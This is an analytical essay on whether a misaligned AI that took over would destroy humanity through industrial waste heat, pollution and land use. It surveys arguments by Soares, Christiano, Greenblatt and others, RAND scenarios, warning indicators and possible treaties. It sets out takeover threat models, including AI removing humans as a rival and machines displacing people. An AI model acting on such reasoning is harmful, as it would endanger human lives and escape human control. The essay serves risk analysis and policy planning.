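The owners of a growing industry would have some reason to limit warming even if they cared nothing for people, because hot air makes machines harder to cool. A chip that can run at 85 °C is 55 degrees hotter than air at 30 °C. If the air warmed by 12 °C, the gap would shrink to 43 degrees, and the owner would need about 28% more cooling equipment. The extra equipment would only be an expense, but the same warming would make most inhabited places deadly for people. Owners would have a much stronger reason to avoid a runaway greenhouse, which would destroy the machines too. But they could stop at 20 W/m² of waste heat, below most estimates of the runaway threshold, and still warm the planet by about 16 °C.

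Self-interest would therefore stop the industry too late. People would survive only if the owners gave some weight to human life or somebody else had the power to stop them.

### The argument from indifference

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares considers an AI that has no concern for people at all. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever the AI wants, it can get more of it with more energy and material.
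2. The Earth and the Sun hold energy and material worth more to the AI than they cost to collect.
3. Collecting them would leave people unable to live here.
4. The AI gives no weight to whether people live.
5. So it collects them, and people die.

A perfectly indifferent AI would burn the world's plants for even a small gain in energy, because it would see no loss in doing so. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there, which is about right for land. The world's plants contain some 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules, enough to run the reference industry for ten days. An AI that cared at all about forests would not burn them for so little energy.

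Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so an AI could find it safer to remove them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking he stated the conclusion more mildly, saying that when an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Yudkowsky makes the same point with money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. To leave Earth its sunlight, a superintelligence would have to give up the same share of the Sun's energy as $77 is of the $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, a French businessman. Arnault could easily spare $77, but we shouldn't therefore expect him to send it to any particular stranger. Yudkowsky also doubts that AI systems would all be content with a little, because a company whose AI went off into the woods with one small solar panel would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious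 one.

### What restraint would cost

Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, replied under Soares's post. He thinks an AI takeover has something like a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and he considers a climate wrecked by rapid industrialisation a much more plausible cause than a shell of machinery around the Sun. But he thinks complete indifference is unlikely, and that anything more than complete indifference might be enough:

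1. Keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's growth by something like a month.
2. A month's delay would cost it a minuscule share of the resources it could eventually have.
3. An AI could easily care that much about the civilisation that made it.
4. So people could survive an AI that cared about them only slightly.

For comparison, Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving nature, honouring gods they doubt exist and many other things that do them no material good.

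The cost of a month looks so small because most of the resources an AI could ever use are in other galaxies. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. A probe leaving now at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach those that are up to about 17 billion light-years away today. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year, and volume depends on the cube of distance, so the share lost is

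3 ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> a year.

A month's delay would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by about one part in 70 billion. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, that is roughly a third of a galaxy.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks preventing catastrophic damage to the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would take even fewer. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take a trillionth, though many people would regard that as death. An AI with only a slight concern for people might therefore boil the oceans and still keep people alive in shelters.

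The length of the delay is guesswork. In a forum exchange about boiling the oceans, one participant guessed that overheating the Earth would save an AI several days compared with moving its industry into space, and thought a few months plausible. In another exchange, someone worried that starting from the Moon and Mercury could be much slower than using the Earth. Another participant replied that growing mainly in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. Neither exchange included a calculation.

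Some of the delay from keeping Earth livable can be estimated. A sunshade big enough to offset the reference industry's waste heat would weigh around 0.9 billion tonnes and take about two days of the industry's output to make and launch, even if the launchers wasted 98% of their energy. Sparing the world's cropland would cause a longer delay. If an industry were doubling every year and running out of land for solar panels, giving up a tenth of the land would set it back by about eight weeks. These figures leave out a great deal, but they suggest that Christiano's estimate of a month is roughly right.

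Shelters would also take only a small share of the reference industry's power. Feeding eight billion people on bacteria grown with electricity would take about 0.03% of it, and growing crops under lamps would take 0.4%. These shares are far larger than a billionth because the AI would have to supply this power long before it owned any galaxies.

### How slight concern could fail

In the forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter objected that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents does not fill 1% of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI might sincerely prefer the Earth with people on it but have a stronger preference for a third of a galaxy, which contains tens of billions of stars. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern,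 one that leads someone to make small sacrifices when they are needed. He pointed out that most people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. This disagreement matters more than the length of the delay, and nobody knows which kind of concern, if either, a superintelligence would have.

Soares accepts that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling people. But he replies to Greenblatt that such a weak preference would probably be distorted, and that the people now alive would probably not satisfy it best. The AI might replace them with something it liked better. Greenblatt also hopes that others, such as aliens the AI met later, would give it something in return for keeping people alive, but Soares finds this too specific to count on.

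The argument could also fail if the AI is impatient. Greenblatt thinks slight concern for people would not be enough if a month's delay reduced the value of the AI's future, as the AI judges it, by more than about one part in a million. Discounting the future by just 0.0012% a year would produce that reduction. Investors commonly discount it by several percent a year. At that rate, the reduction would be several thousand parts in a million, and the AI would have to care about people much more to accept the delay.

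The AI might also never get round to it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are bad at very small, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work.

Greenblatt roughly estimated that if misaligned AI systems took over, industrial expansion would have a 25% chance of killing a large share of people and a 15% chance of killing everyone. In the later discussion, he raised the chance that it would kill more than half of people to about 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. He thought there was only a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough to use a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive without getting anything in return. He calls the original notes "low-effort", and the figures are best read as a record of how unsure he is.

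### Rivals

A month's delay matters far more to an AI that has competitors. The total resources available would hardly change if everyone waited a few days, but if only one side waited, the other could end up with a much larger share. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

How far a side falls behind when it pauses depends on how fast industry doubles. If industry doubles every year, a side that pauses for a month ends up with a rival 6% larger than itself. If it doubled every ten days, the rival would be eight times as large. A three-day lead would make a side only 0.6% larger than its rival in the first case and 23% larger in the second. At the yearly doubling that Binder's data support, a lead of a few days would decide only a very even contest, though the eight weeks it might take to spare the cropland could matter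 more.

Rivalry also weakens the owners' selfish reasons to keep the planet cool. Someone who owns 1% of the industry and builds a new reactor gets all the benefit but suffers about 1% of the damage its heat does to machines. All the owners might be better off with a limit, but each would gain by exceeding it.

AI systems could agree to limit the warming. One forum participant expected that by the time AI systems could boil the oceans, they would be good enough at negotiating to avoid fighting. Another replied that several AI systems could divide up the Sun and the Earth peacefully and leave people out of the negotiations. An agreement to protect the machines might allow 16 °C of warming. For people to benefit, at least one party with bargaining power would have to ask for something on their behalf. Soares expects little drawn-out fighting because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive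 lead.

A peaceful start might not last either. The blogger Raemon, in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), grants many optimistic assumptions, including that the first superintelligences are fairly kind, defences against rogue machines work and the Earth is a protected zone. But digital minds can copy themselves, and those that seize more resources can make more copies. Once they have claimed the rest of the solar system, they would be tempted to take the Earth too. Raemon guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that most biological humans would be gone within 10 to 80 years. The kinder minds could prevent this by setting up lasting safeguards while they still outnumbered the others.

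### Whether people would fight

People would probably resist as the oceans heated up. One critic of Greenblatt's estimate argued in 2026 that this makes an intermediate death toll unlikely, because people would either defeat the AI early or threaten it enough that it exterminated them. The critic gave an 8% chance that a superintelligence would kill between 1% and 99% of humanity, a 63% chance that it would kill fewer, and a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo.

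The critic is probably right that people would resist, but it is less clear that resistance would lead to one extreme or the other. A defeated population could be too weak to be worth hunting down and still lose its harvests. The physical changes also would not kill everyone at once, since people in cold or high places could outlive the rest by years.

*Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes a RAND exercise that gives some idea of how ready governments are. Participants faced a large cyberattack whose cause was unclear. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that if a rogue AI was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread through so many systems. They wanted governments to prepare better tools for analysing attacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis. These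 are opinions from one exercise, and a factory is easier to find than a piece of software. But people trying to shut down an automated industry would need working communications and power, which such an attack could cut off first.

### Can it happen by accident?

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of the RAND team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four conditions. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal and gain control of the weapons, factories or other systems needed to cause it. It would also have to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing. Finally, it would have to keep operating after society collapsed to kill the survivors.

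Nobody in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario wants extinction or has to hide anything. Businesses let language models handle their correspondence, and households buy robots and come to see them as friends. Courts and parliaments grant some robots legal rights, and a few countries let AI systems stand for office, where many of them govern well. By 2030 people are a minority of the electorate. When solar panels replace farms, people protest but no longer have the votes or money to stop it. The machines kill those who turn to violence, and most of the others starve.

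The machines in this story control the physical economy and can run it without people, so two of Vermeer's conditions hold. Only a deliberate plot would need the other two. His claim about accidents also depends on the size of the economy. At today's rate of emissions, sulphur hexafluoride would take 28,000 years to reach roughly the amount in RAND's climate scenario, but only 28 years if emissions were a thousand times higher. The Sociable describes the RAND report as finding that AI is *currently* unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, a claim that is easier to defend.

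One weakness of Critch and Tsimerman's scenario is that it requires people to give up their majority, their property and finally their food supply within a few years, and to lose every chance to reverse course. Voters who still had power would probably object well before the last farms closed.

Other critics of the RAND work think its test was too demanding because it asked whether an AI could kill everyone directly, which conquerors rarely need to do. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. This is a good objection to treating extinction as a single operation. It also applies to industrial damage, because after a surrender nobody would be left to enforce a limit on heat or pollution.

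### Early signs

Instruments would detect most of these changes long before they became lethal. The table assumes that industry doubles every year from its present size and that each by-product grows with it.

| Change | What to watch | When it would stand out | When the danger becomes extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on farmland | Satellite photographs | At once | Year 5 |
| CFCs, if production restarted at its 1980s peak | Air samples | Within months | Year 8 |
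| Mining dust | Satellite measurements of optical depth | Year 5, when it matches desert dust | Year 10 |
| Carbon dioxide taken from the air | Air samples | Year 3 or 4 | Year 10 |
| Waste heat | Energy statistics and the Earth's energy imbalance | Year 5, when it roughly equals today's imbalance | Year 11 |
| Oxygen loss from burning carbon | The ratio of oxygen to nitrogen | Year 1 or 2 | Year 13 |
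| Sulphur hexafluoride | Air samples | Year 1 or 2 | Year 14 |

Warning time is shortest for farmland, where damage to food supplies could come first. A deliberate project could leave even less time, because the reference industry could build and launch a complete sunshade within days. Inspectors would therefore have to look for the factories and launchers.

The world already has instruments to measure the gases, but only a few institutions run them. In 2025 the White House proposed ending funding for the US observatory at Mauna Loa, which was still reporting carbon dioxide readings in July 2026.

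### What treaties have managed

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that governments can stop an industry from ruining the air. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. After air samples exposed CFC-11 production that violated the treaty, the extra emissions largely stopped within a few years.

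Governments have done much worse with carbon dioxide. They agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but fossil fuel emissions have since risen by roughly 70%. Cutting emissions was difficult because fossil fuels were the world's main source of energy and millions of businesses depended on them. Any country that cut emissions also bore the cost itself but shared the benefit with everyone.

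Sulphur hexafluoride looks more like the CFC problem, since substitutes exist for many uses, and in 2026 the European Union began banning the gas in some new switchgear. Vermeer recommends restricting such chemicals whether or not AI is a threat. Waste heat looks more like the carbon dioxide problem, but harder to solve, because cleaner methods cannot prevent it. No treaty limits waste heat, and a 1977 convention that bans hostile changes to the environment would not apply to a factory's by-products.

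The other difficulty is speed. Governments took 13 years to get from the first scientific warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol. In that time, an industry that doubled every year would grow 8,000-fold and warm the Earth by more than 12 °C. At that pace, treaty negotiations would have to begin before the industry started growing.

A first rule could cap the new heat that industry releases at the Earth's surface. If the cap were set at 50 times the world's present energy use, waste heat would add up to about 2 W/m² and eventually warm the planet by 1.6 °C. That would still allow 125 kilowatts per person, more than ten times what an average American uses now. Any further growth would have to happen in space. A second rule could protect cropland and the water it needs. Inspectors could check compliance with both rules fairly easily, since large power stations and solar farms are visible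 from orbit. But if energy use doubled every year, it would not reach the cap until the middle of the sixth year, and by then the machines might run the power stations, the satellites and the inspectorate.
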